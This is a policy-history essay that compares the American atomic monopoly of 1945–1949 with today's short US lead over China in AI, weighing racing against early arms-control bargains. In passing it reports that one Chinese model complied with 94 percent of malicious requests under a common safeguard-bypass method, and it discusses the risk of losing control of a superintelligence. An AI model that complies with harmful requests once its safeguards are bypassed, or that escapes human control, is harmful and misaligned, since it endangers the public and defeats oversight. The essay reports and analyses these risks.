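# The US nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949 as a precedent for short leads in AI

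## The four years of monopoly and the comparison with AI

American scientists set off the first atomic explosion in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Only the United States had atomic weapons between those dates, a period historians call the atomic monopoly. Britain and Canada had a small share in the monopoly because they had joined the American wartime programme and kept some of the theory, practical knowledge and raw material, but the plants and the bombs were American.

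Historians of the Cold War have argued for decades about what the United States did with its four-year nuclear monopoly and what it could have done. People who argue about AI now discuss the same period because they see a similar situation today. American companies build the strongest AI models, Chinese companies follow some months behind, and nobody is sure what the United States should do with that lead.

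### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction in which neutrons split the nuclei of heavy atoms, releasing more neutrons that split further nuclei. The two main bomb materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs naturally in a usable form. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their slight difference in mass until uranium-235 makes up, typically, 90 percent or more. Operators make plutonium by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then extract it from the spent fuel in a chemical plant. Extraction is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive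 that workers must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding.

The managers of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bombs, pursued uranium and plutonium at the same time because they could not be sure that either would work. They ran three uranium enrichment methods side by side at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and built plutonium production reactors and separation plants at Hanford, Washington. Even so, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, they did not have enough material for the first bombs until mid-1945. The uranium bomb had a fairly simple design, in which a gun inside the casing fired one piece of uranium into another. In 1944 scientists found that the gun would not work for plutonium, so they had to squeeze a plutonium core with explosives instead. They doubted this method enough to want a trial before anyone used it in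 war, and they held one, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

The Manhattan Project was an industrial effort as much as a scientific one. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) broke down the roughly $1.9 billion that the project had cost by the end of 1945. About 80 percent went on the plants that made bomb material, and 4 percent went on Los Alamos, the laboratory where J. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues designed the weapons. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

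Secrecy could therefore protect only part of the monopoly. Wellerstein points out that physicists all over the world knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas of enrichment before Hiroshima. They lacked the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering and, above all, the factories. American officials understood this early. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a State Department committee and its scientific advisers finished in March 1946 and the Atomic Archive reprints, divided the monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The officials thought that a rival who received all the theory might save nothing, or perhaps "a year or so", but would still face a programme of many years. They admitted that this was a guess, since they did not know how far any rival had got.

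Events bore them out fairly well. The production reactor held the Soviets up more than any lack of ideas. Their physicists had begun on the theory in the middle of the war, and their spies inside the Manhattan Project had sent home significant details of the American work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviets achieved their first chain reaction on 25 December 1946 but did not get a production reactor working satisfactorily until the autumn of 1948. The bomb followed in less than a year.

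The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Soviets were slowed most by a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry, and the competing needs of a civilian economy wrecked by the war. The uranium shortage was partly the work of General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who had secretly cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. This only delayed the Soviets, because uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful once people looked for it. It is harder to say how much time spying saved them, and a rival without spies might well have needed longer than four years.

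So the length of the monopoly mostly reflects how long a ruthless government took to find ore and build an industry. Several writers on AI have noticed this and looked for a modern equivalent of the ore. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about governing AI, and found that some of them compare the role of advanced computer chips to that of uranium and plutonium in the 1940s.

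### The dates

- 16 July 1945: Manhattan Project scientists explode a plutonium device in the Trinity test.
- 6 August 1945: An American aircraft drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima.
- 9 August 1945: An American aircraft drops a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki, and Japan announces its surrender within a week.
- 14 June 1946: Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presents to a United Nations commission the Baruch Plan for international control, which in the language of the time meant putting atomic materials and plants under an international authority.
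- June 1948 to May 1949: Soviet forces blockade the western sectors of Berlin by road, rail and water, and American and British aircraft supply the city until the blockade ends.
- 29 August 1949: The Soviet Union explodes its first atomic bomb, which President Harry Truman reveals to the public on 23 September.
- Mid-1950s: In the "bomber gap" scare, American officials fear, wrongly, that the Soviet Union is pulling ahead in long-range bombers.
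- 1957 to 1961: In the "missile gap" scare, which the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik feeds, Americans fear the same about long-range missiles, again wrongly.

The two scares came after the monopoly had ended, but they are still relevant to the comparison with AI, because a country that plans to act on its lead has to know whether it has one.

### What a short lead is worth

A *lead* is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can already do. *Parity* is rough equality between rivals' forces or capabilities. A follower can close a particular lead without reaching parity, as the Soviet test shows. In August 1949 the Soviets matched what the Americans had done at Trinity, so that lead had lasted a little over four years. But they had set off one device, while the Americans had a stockpile and the aircraft to deliver it. Parity in nuclear forces took roughly another two decades.

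In the 1940s a state either had a bomb or did not, and the US monopoly ended with the first Soviet test. AI companies, by contrast, release stronger models every few months, so one company can stay nine months ahead for years while its rival keeps matching its older models. A "nine-month lead" can therefore mean either that the rival takes nine months to match each model or that the lead will be gone in nine months. A comparison with the nuclear monopoly needs to specify which meaning it uses.

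A country that is ahead can either race or seek an early bargain. *Racing* means putting speed ahead of caution or negotiation to gain or keep a lead. An *early bargain* is an agreement in which the leader gives up part of its advantage, while it still has one, in return for limits on all sides. It differs in timing from the arms treaties of the later Cold War, which the superpowers signed when neither was far ahead.

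If a country's lead will last only months or a few years, is that a reason to race, a reason to negotiate while still ahead, or no reason for either?

A short lead weakens both the case for winning and the case for bargaining. It lowers the value of winning because the rival will soon have the same thing, so the winner must gain whatever it wants quickly and in a form that outlasts the lead. It also leaves little time to bargain. Baruch presented the American plan almost eleven months after Trinity. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947, about a year and a half after Trinity, when the monopoly still had more than two years to run. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead in AI at six to nine months. If an American offer on AI took as long to prepare as Baruch's, China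 would match the models that prompted it before it was presented, though the United States might by then have newer models to bargain with.

American leaders in 1945 expected the monopoly to end, but nobody knew when. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) reminded the public that he and the British and Canadian prime ministers had declared in November 1945 that no single nation could in fact have a monopoly of atomic weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report said only that the situation would change profoundly within "five to twenty years". A government that expects its lead to last twenty years will plan differently from one that expects five, and the monopoly ended in 1949, sooner than either would have expected.

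### Who draws the comparison now

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford, drew the parallel directly in June. The occasion was Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had found serious security holes in widely used software. Ferguson reckoned that for at least six months the United States would have such a model and China would not. The world, he wrote, was entering "a period like that between August 1945 and August 1949". He called the analogy imperfect, and he used it to argue for détente with China, an easing of the rivalry through arms control. (He starts the clock at Hiroshima, whereas Gordin starts it at Trinity. The difference is three weeks.)

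The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites the monopoly as evidence against the idea that the first country to reach very advanced AI will win for good: "America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years." The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the monopoly among the episodes that experts and officials use to try to imagine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work.

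The Manhattan Project, which produced the monopoly, is an even more popular comparison for AI. Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) collects examples from government. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the comparison is misdirecting policy.

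There is a decent reason to study the monopoly even if AI is not much like a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe it as a rare moment when influential people inside the state that held a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up. They also warn that it is a single case. One large shock could have changed the outcome (no agreement, then an arms race), so the outcome alone proves little. They would rather study what decision-makers knew, what they believed about the other side, and how they changed their minds.

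Opinion on what the precedent means for AI falls into three camps.

- Some hold that the leader should keep its advantage and use it, as Michaela Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, imply by rejecting an arms-control agreement outright.
- Some hold, with Ferguson, that the leader should trade part of its advantage for an arms-control agreement before the advantage runs out.
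- And some hold, with Gibbons, that the bomb is a poor guide to AI, so that policy built on the likeness will go wrong.

Much of their disagreement is about the historical record. They differ over how long leads last, what the United States gained from the monopoly while it lasted, why the Baruch Plan failed, and whether rivals ever sign agreements before they are roughly equal.

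## The case for keeping and using a lead

General Leslie Groves argued for an American lead in atomic weapons twelve weeks before he knew the plutonium bomb would work. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, he wrote that if the United States continued to lead in these weapons, "its future will be much safer". Americans who want their country to keep its lead in AI make much the same claim, but they have had to add to it because their lead is shorter and AI poses dangers to the country that builds it.

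### The argument in the 1940s

Zaidi and Dafoe quote Groves telling Congress in January 1946 that either the world must have a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable" agreement outlawing atomic weapons, or the United States and its dependable allies must have "exclusive supremacy in the field". If there were going to be atomic weapons, he added, Americans must have "the best, the biggest and the most".

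Groves had explained what he thought an "enforceable" agreement would require when he testified to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) in November. Inspectors would have to go everywhere and "nose into everyone's business throughout the world", even checking blackboards, because physicists had worked out the theory of the bomb on them. He expected inspectors to stay loyal to their own countries, so he would want his own inspector in every plant, and a second man to make sure that the first "was still my man". If a government turned an inspector away from a city, blaming bad roads or smallpox, the United States would have to be ready to start a war over it at once, and he did not believe that Americans would ever do that. So Groves was willing to give up the bomb, but on terms that he doubted anyone could meet for the time being.

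When the committee's chairman asked whether it would be easier to act before other nations had the bomb, Groves said he was very much in favour of rapid action, abroad as well as at home. He also thought imperfect inspection was better than none, but he wanted the plants to keep running in the meantime. He told the senators that soldiers could store a greased gun and have it ready again in 30 days, but that nobody could do this with an enrichment plant, or reassemble the Los Alamos laboratory in peacetime once its scientists had gone home. He called the work "absolutely essential to our avoiding national suicide", and Time reported his estimate of the cost as $500 million a year.

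That same month Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, wrote to the secretary of state to answer the question "what do we do with our bombs in the meantime". In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, they assumed that the country would go on making at least the explosive material while diplomats talked. That material would be useful for generating power one day, whatever the diplomats decided.

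Other officials wanted to use the monopoly as well as keep it. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, argued in the spring of 1945 for pushing ahead with research and production as fast as possible and using the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Historians call this *atomic diplomacy*, which means using possession of the bomb, through threats or hints, to win concessions. Some Americans went much further and called for *preventive war*, an attack on a rival now for fear of what it will be able to do later. A committee of senior officials that advised on the bomb leaned towards Byrnes's view, tentatively deciding that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements with the Soviet Union.

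Bernard Baruch's phrase "winning weapons" became associated with this outlook. When he presented the American plan in June 1946, he said that a country would need more than words before it gave up any such weapons, and the historian Gregg Herken later titled his history of the monopoly *The Winning Weapon*. On this view, a country whose bomb can win wars has no reason to give it up without getting a lot in return.

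In their *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission* (1946), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the United States was in the best position to lead the world towards control of atomic weapons because it alone had them, but that "This preeminence will wane with the passage of time". They concluded that it should take all possible action before other nations had weapons of their own. A page or so later they advised that "Progress should not be hurried" and that Americans should share no specialised technical information until satisfactory safeguards existed, which would have been hard to reconcile with acting before the monopoly ended.

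James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, had the best answer to how a country should use an advantage that is running out. In a letter to a senator in December 1947, he described the time before any rival could attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction as "years of opportunity". During those years, he argued, the country could spend less on its own forces than its generals thought safe and put the money into rebuilding Western Europe, because the bomb would discourage an attack. Early in 1948 he supported the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery, before the House of Representatives. His *Statement of James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense* endorsed the secretary of state's account of why Europe needed help and how much it should get.

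Forrestal's version of the argument is stronger than Groves's because it does not depend on a lasting lead. The monopoly only had to last until Western Europe had recovered, and the recovery would remain after the Soviets had a bomb.

### The argument about AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in AI in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to arrive within about a decade and to give whoever had it first a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there first, and by a wide margin. He argued that a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let them "cash in" part of it by spending time on safety when the technology became dangerous.

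Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) set a target for the American lead in AI. It describes two possible worlds. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028 and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese companies are a few months behind or level. Anthropic estimated that the lead was already at least several months, and thought that the United States could "lock in" the longer one by acting soon. It defined the lead as the time China would need to match each new American model. With the longer lead, China would have no equivalent of the 2028 models until 2029 or 2030.

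Anthropic asked governments to stop Chinese laboratories from getting American chips by smuggling them or by renting data centres abroad. It also asked them to punish distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, and to help American companies sell AI to the rest of the world. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories for customers and stands to gain from all of this, so its argument deserves close scrutiny, but that is no reason to dismiss it. The newsletter ChinAI was harsher in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, which compared the company's writing on China to religious dogma and complained that it was unwilling to consider contradictory evidence.

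The Trump administration shares the aim, though it says less about what the lead is for. Ferguson records that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from passing laws that hindered "the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

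Together, these advocates argue that a rival's lead would be worse than one's own, that an agreement needs strength behind it, that a lead in AI may compound even though the US lead in nuclear weapons did not, and that a lead gives the leader time to make AI safe.

### If the rival led instead

During the war, Winston Churchill told Vannevar Bush that unless Britain and America worked together, Germany or Russia might be first to build a weapon they could use for "international blackmail". Hardly anyone in Washington would have disagreed, and it is hard to argue that the world would have been better off if Stalin had held the monopoly.

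Anthropic makes the equivalent claim about the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and powerful AI could do that work instead. The company also points to its own model Mythos, which is very good at finding security holes. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

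Another argument for keeping a lead is that American laboratories may take more care over safety. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories published any results of safety tests. American government testers found that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. The difference is large, but it concerns whether a model will help a criminal, and is weaker evidence of whether the laboratory could control a much more capable one.

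Many Chinese companies that are behind the American laboratories release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone who has the parameters can also strip out the safeguards. A longer American lead would delay the release of a dangerous ability in this form but would not prevent it. Defenders would gain 12 to 24 months to prepare.

Rendall and colleagues accept that a race has a loser but still think racing is a mistake. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. The prospect of one country dominating the rest would frighten the others and could make war more likely. They worry most about a danger that did not exist in 1945, that people might lose control of a superintelligence. If that happened, it would matter very little which country had built it. So the claim that a rival's lead would be worse is strong if the fear is misuse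 by a government, but weak if the fear is loss of control.

Any country can make the same claim. A Chinese official can reason that an American lead would be worse than a Chinese one. Americans have also guessed wrong before about whether a rival was racing, and they could be wrong about Beijing.

### Bargaining from strength

Anthropic says that it wants talks with China on safety, and it thinks the prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", since an advantage gives the United States something to bargain with. Dodge and Hochberg do not need this part of the argument, because they reject an agreement on AI arms control outright.

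One reasonable argument for a lead is that it helps a government secure and enforce an agreement. A rival that expects to lose a race has a motive to call it off, and an agreement does little if nobody can punish violations. The Joint Chiefs made the second point in 1946. They wrote that no inspection system would be perfect and "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee", so effective sanctions mattered just as much as inspection.

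The monopoly was an unusually good test of whether strength makes a weaker rival more willing to deal, and the people who tried to use it that way were disappointed. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested that the United States consider how to use its monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state. By September, Zaidi and Dafoe write, he had decided that the Soviets would never make such concessions. He proposed a direct agreement instead, under which they would not build a bomb, in return for help with peaceful atomic energy. A year earlier, Bush had warned Stimson that if Britain and America held the bomb closely, they might provoke the Soviets into extraordinary efforts to build their own. The Soviet programme did speed up after Hiroshima, although Stalin might well have ordered a bomb in any case.

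A lead can also make a government comfortable without a deal, which gives it little reason to improve its offer. Zaidi and Dafoe report that, according to most historians, Baruch and his associates did not try harder to reach an agreement because they thought the United States would remain dominant in atomic weapons for decades even if the talks failed.

An American advantage in AI might still change China's position. Other leaders may negotiate differently from Stalin, who could reasonably expect to have a bomb within a few years whatever the Americans did. A rival that expects to catch up will wait, while one that expects to fall further behind every year may prefer to negotiate now. The bargaining argument for an AI lead is therefore much stronger if the lead grows by itself.

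### Whether an AI lead compounds

Having atomic bombs does not help a country build more of them or build them faster. When a senator asked Groves in 1945 whether other nations could catch up, he said they eventually would in engineering and operation if the United States stood still. The country could stay ahead if it kept advancing.

AI differs because it can do AI research. A better model helps its makers write code and run experiments, so the next model comes sooner and helps them more. This is what people mean when they say a lead in AI *compounds*. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, each round comes so much faster than the last that the leader's models go from roughly human ability to superintelligence before anyone else can respond. Anthropic's milder version centres on computing power. A company with more chips can run more experiments and so find better training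 methods, and the advantage reinforces itself as the company's models do more of the experimenting.

Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents have taken on a crucial role in AI engineering. Anthropic wrote in its May paper that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of new models, and that it expected the cycle to shorten as models did more of the research. But the paper doesn't quantify the speed-up, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion.

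If they are right and the leader is speeding up, whether it is getting further away depends on the follower. Suppose two companies each made one unit of progress a month, and one was nine months ahead, giving it a lead of nine units. The leader then doubles its speed.

If the follower goes through the same change nine months later, it still reaches every level nine months after the leader did. But once both companies are working at the new speed, that nine-month lead amounts to 18 units of progress, twice as many as before.

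If the follower cannot speed up, the leader gains an extra unit every month. After a year the gap has grown from 9 units to 21, and the follower, still making one unit a month, is 21 months behind. Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months depends on this second case. AI research by AI makes any lead more valuable, but lengthens it only if the rival cannot get the same help.

Anthropic thinks that a shortage of chips will hold China to the slower speed. It cites an estimate that China's Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and another that tighter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Ratios this large make the theory plausible, but they also raise the question of why the US lead has so far been only several months.

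The company's explanation is that Chinese laboratories have been cheating by using smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, and that they use American models to speed up their own research. If so, Chinese companies are already getting some help from the leader, and the present situation looks more like the case in which the lead stays the same length. Nobody has yet tested whether better enforcement would change this. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and others who doubt that the acceleration will carry over into the wider economy or the military, since even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

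Another difference between AI and the bomb supports the case for a long lead. Once a state has a *second-strike capability*, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, additional bombs add little to its power. Groves partly recognised this in 1945, when he told the senators that having ten times as many bombs as anyone else would not make the country absolutely safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, so a follower in AI could not make itself secure by reaching a modest level and staying there, as the Soviet Union eventually could with nuclear weapons.

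### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

The war was over and no other country had a bomb when Groves told senators in November 1945 that his plants no longer had to rush materials through. "The pressure of time is gone," he said. People who want a long lead in AI hope it would bring similar relief and let everyone slow down a little. Anthropic argues that when Chinese companies are close behind, American companies release models faster and skip prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

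The AI model Mythos is a small example of how a lead can improve safety. Anthropic released it only to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders could do this work first because no rival had made an equally strong model available to attackers. However, fixing software is a much easier use of a lead than learning how to control a superintelligence.

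The main objection is that a leader under pressure may never use its lead to be careful. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to superintelligence to become a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. The other arguments for a lead add to the pressure. If a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, every month of caution is a risk. If leads compound, giving up a month now may mean losing several later. Somebody who believed all of this would find it very hard to decide when to stop and be careful.

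Something like this happened in Washington in the spring of 2026. According to Ferguson, Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May that would have let developers voluntarily submit their advanced models to federal agencies for review before release. He postponed it, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that". He gave the lead itself as his reason for not giving up any of it. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. This is a single episode under a president who dislikes regulation anyway, but it is what the objection predicts.

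A national lead also does not reduce competition among domestic companies. Ferguson describes two races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. Even if every American company were two years ahead of every Chinese one, Anthropic would still be competing closely with OpenAI and Google, and it would face much the same pressure to release its next model quickly.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic reply that a lead is useful if it makes caution possible, even if it doesn't guarantee it. Whatever its intentions, a company two months ahead cannot stop for six months of safety work without falling behind, but a company two years ahead can. They would add that fear causes much of the haste, so a government that felt secure would be more willing to make rules. The first argument is surely right. The second is a guess about how leaders behave when they feel safe, and the events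 of that May count somewhat against it. It also doesn't address the race among the American companies.

The reply would be more convincing if the people who make it said in advance how much of the lead they would use, and for what. Forrestal could do that because he had a programme for rebuilding Europe and asked Congress to fund it. Anthropic's three recommendations are all ways of gaining or keeping a lead, and none of them commits a company or a government to giving up even a month of it for safety.

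## The case for trading a lead early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to start bargaining over the atomic bomb more than a year before it had one. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project and begin talks on international control.

### An offer before the bomb existed

In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) warned that atomic weapons could change how countries dealt with and competed against one another. He set out his proposal most fully in a memorandum for Roosevelt that July. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he expected an arms race unless countries exchanged all their information, let their scientists work together and gave one another some guarantee of common security. He didn't explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to any existing bombs and plants.

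Churchill and Roosevelt turned him down within weeks. They met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944 and signed a short note, which the State Department publishes as the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister* (1944). In it they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to an agreement, and called for "the utmost secrecy". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to the copy in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.)

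Vannevar Bush was unhappy that Roosevelt had settled so much with Churchill without asking his American advisers. In the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". Five days later, he and James Conant, the president of Harvard, sent Secretary of War Henry Stimson a compromise between Bohr's openness and Churchill's secrecy. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping the manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up international inspection. They thought other countries could catch up within four years.

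Churchill and Roosevelt had less to protect than they supposed, because Soviet spies were already inside the project. Stalin could learn from them that his allies were building a bomb and hiding it from him. The offer Bohr proposed would have told the Soviets little that was new, and it might have removed one cause of distrust.

In June 1945, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, took up the argument in what became known as the Franck Report. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on empty land in front of foreign observers before using it in war. It argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to trust a later American proposal to abolish such weapons. The committee also doubted that secrecy would hold rivals back for more than a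 few years. The government used the bomb without demonstrating it first, so anyone who wanted an agreement had to seek it after Hiroshima.

### Stimson's change of mind

Stimson did not at first advocate an early bargain. On 25 April 1945 he told Harry Truman, who had been president for less than two weeks, that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, was "a primary question of our foreign relations" (Stimson, 1945). At Potsdam in July he still hoped to use the Soviet desire for a share in the bomb to bring about change inside Russia. The historian James Chace writes in *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (1996) that Stimson had thought of the bomb as a "master card" for settling the postwar world.

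Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, changed his mind after Hiroshima. In mid-August, while recovering from a small heart attack, he went to the Adirondacks to rest and to work out a proposal with his assistant, John McCloy. McCloy described the ideas to James Byrnes, the secretary of state, who was preparing to meet the Soviet foreign minister in London. Byrnes expected the Soviets to need a long time to catch up. He told McCloy he would get more from the talks with the bomb "in his hip pocket", even if he never threatened anyone.

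*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dated 11 September, was partly a reply to Byrnes. Stimson guessed that the Soviets would need between four and twenty years to build a bomb, but he thought the exact number mattered much less than whether they were "willing and cooperative partners" when they got it. If the Americans went on negotiating about other things with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own. Once they had it, they would be much less likely to sign the agreement that everyone would then need.

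He admitted that his own course was a gamble on Soviet good faith, and that it might let the Soviets produce bombs a little sooner. He weighed the loss of some months of a monopoly that would end anyway against a bitter arms race that might rule out an agreement for good. He wrote that the aim was a bargain that would save civilisation "not for five or for twenty years, but forever".

Unusually, this argument does not depend on the length of the lead, because even a leader who expects to stay ahead for twenty years will have to live with the rival after that.

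Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then make an offer directly to the Soviets. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviets did the same, and it would impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one without the others' consent. They might also share the commercial uses of atomic energy. Stimson wanted to keep smaller countries out at first because he thought the Soviets would not take a large conference seriously. France and China could join later, and the United Nations after that.

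Stopping work would have been a real concession, since Groves thought nobody could quickly restart an enrichment plant or put Los Alamos back together. The memorandum's weak point is that Stimson did not mention inspection. He relied on trust instead, writing that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". That was a lot to ask of a government dealing with Stalin, though it is a reasonable rule among colleagues.

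### How the proposal lost

Truman read the memorandum with Stimson on 12 September and agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence". He asked Stimson to present it to the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office.

The proposal had more support in that meeting than its later failure suggests. The notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) show seven people agreeing with Stimson, though one of them wanted to wait six months before deciding anything. Only three clearly wanted to keep the secret. Stimson told them, "We do not have a secret to give away", because "the secret will give itself away."

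Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, made the most serious case against him. Vinson said that if the United States shared this information, it ought to share everything about its other weapons too, and that it might get nothing back. He reminded the others that the country had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war and then fallen asleep until the Japanese attack. Tom Clark, the attorney general, wanted to "carry a big stick". According to Chace, the fiercest opponent was James Forrestal, the navy secretary, who regarded the bomb as the property of the American people.

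The discussion had shifted from how to approach the Soviets to whether to give them the bomb, which nobody had proposed. Truman said he was thinking only of scientific knowledge. Patterson later backed Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but made clear that he did not propose revealing how to make bombs. By then, a New York Times story, preserved in Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, had already wrongly reported that Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, proposed revealing the secret to Russia. The chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee called for complete secrecy.

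Truman then tried to hold both positions. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements to prevent "a desperate armament race". Soon after, he told reporters in Tennessee that if the Soviets wanted to match American know-how, they would have to do it "on their own hook".

Byrnes mattered more than the cabinet did. According to State Department minutes from October (Office of the Historian, 1945), he said he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend international consultation and that his views were closest to General Groves's. His best reason, recorded in other minutes from that month (Office of the Historian, 1945), was that any cooperation would depend on free inspection, and American representatives could not even move around freely in Romania and Bulgaria. He expected much worse in the Soviet Union.

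After Stimson retired, Byrnes chose to take the question to the United Nations, using a plan he had asked Bush to prepare. Dean Acheson, who had defended Stimson's idea in the cabinet, thought this was nearly the opposite of what Stimson had proposed. The UN approach led to the Baruch Plan of June 1946.

Chace thinks that Stimson's approach might well have produced an agreement. It's impossible to know, because the United States never made the offer. Stimson left office, and the man who took charge of the question wanted to see what the bomb could get him first. Stalin might have refused the offer, or accepted it and cheated, but the Americans would have learned something useful about him either way.

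### A rival that might attack

Stimson feared that a distrustful rival would work harder on its own bomb. People who want an early bargain over AI share that worry, and they also fear that a rival would attack before the leader's advantage became overwhelming.

Ferguson thinks China has good reason to be afraid. If an American model can find unknown flaws in almost any software, the Chinese government has to consider that the United States might use it for a crippling cyberattack. He expects China to want to move first, and thinks its most obvious move is in the Taiwan Strait. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, and controlling it would give China what it most lacks. Instead of invading, China could announce that it would collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, and leave the Americans to decide whether to fight over it. Ferguson adds that the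 war with Iran has used up a good deal of American ammunition.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more general version of the argument. It grants two assumptions made by people who want to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that governments understand this. The advantage could be decisive against a country like China only if it broke China's second-strike capability. China would therefore have to regard an American project as a threat to its existence, and it might decide that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than letting the project finish.

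Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States might race without provoking a Chinese attack, and none of them helps much. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no rival to beat. The United States might hide its progress, but data centres, power use and researchers' movements are hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself and see no need to attack, but that means a close race, with none of the spare time that Leopold Aschenbrenner hoped to spend on safety. Spying makes the leader's position worse, because the lead shrinks if Chinese spies can steal the research, and an attack becomes more tempting if they cannot.

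This argument is good mainly against people who hold those assumptions. If AI strengthens armies gradually and rivals can copy it as they go, countries have less to gain from racing and less to fear. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues share the worry that China might attack, but they also list several reasons to doubt it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so officials may dismiss it as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless commercial activity. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

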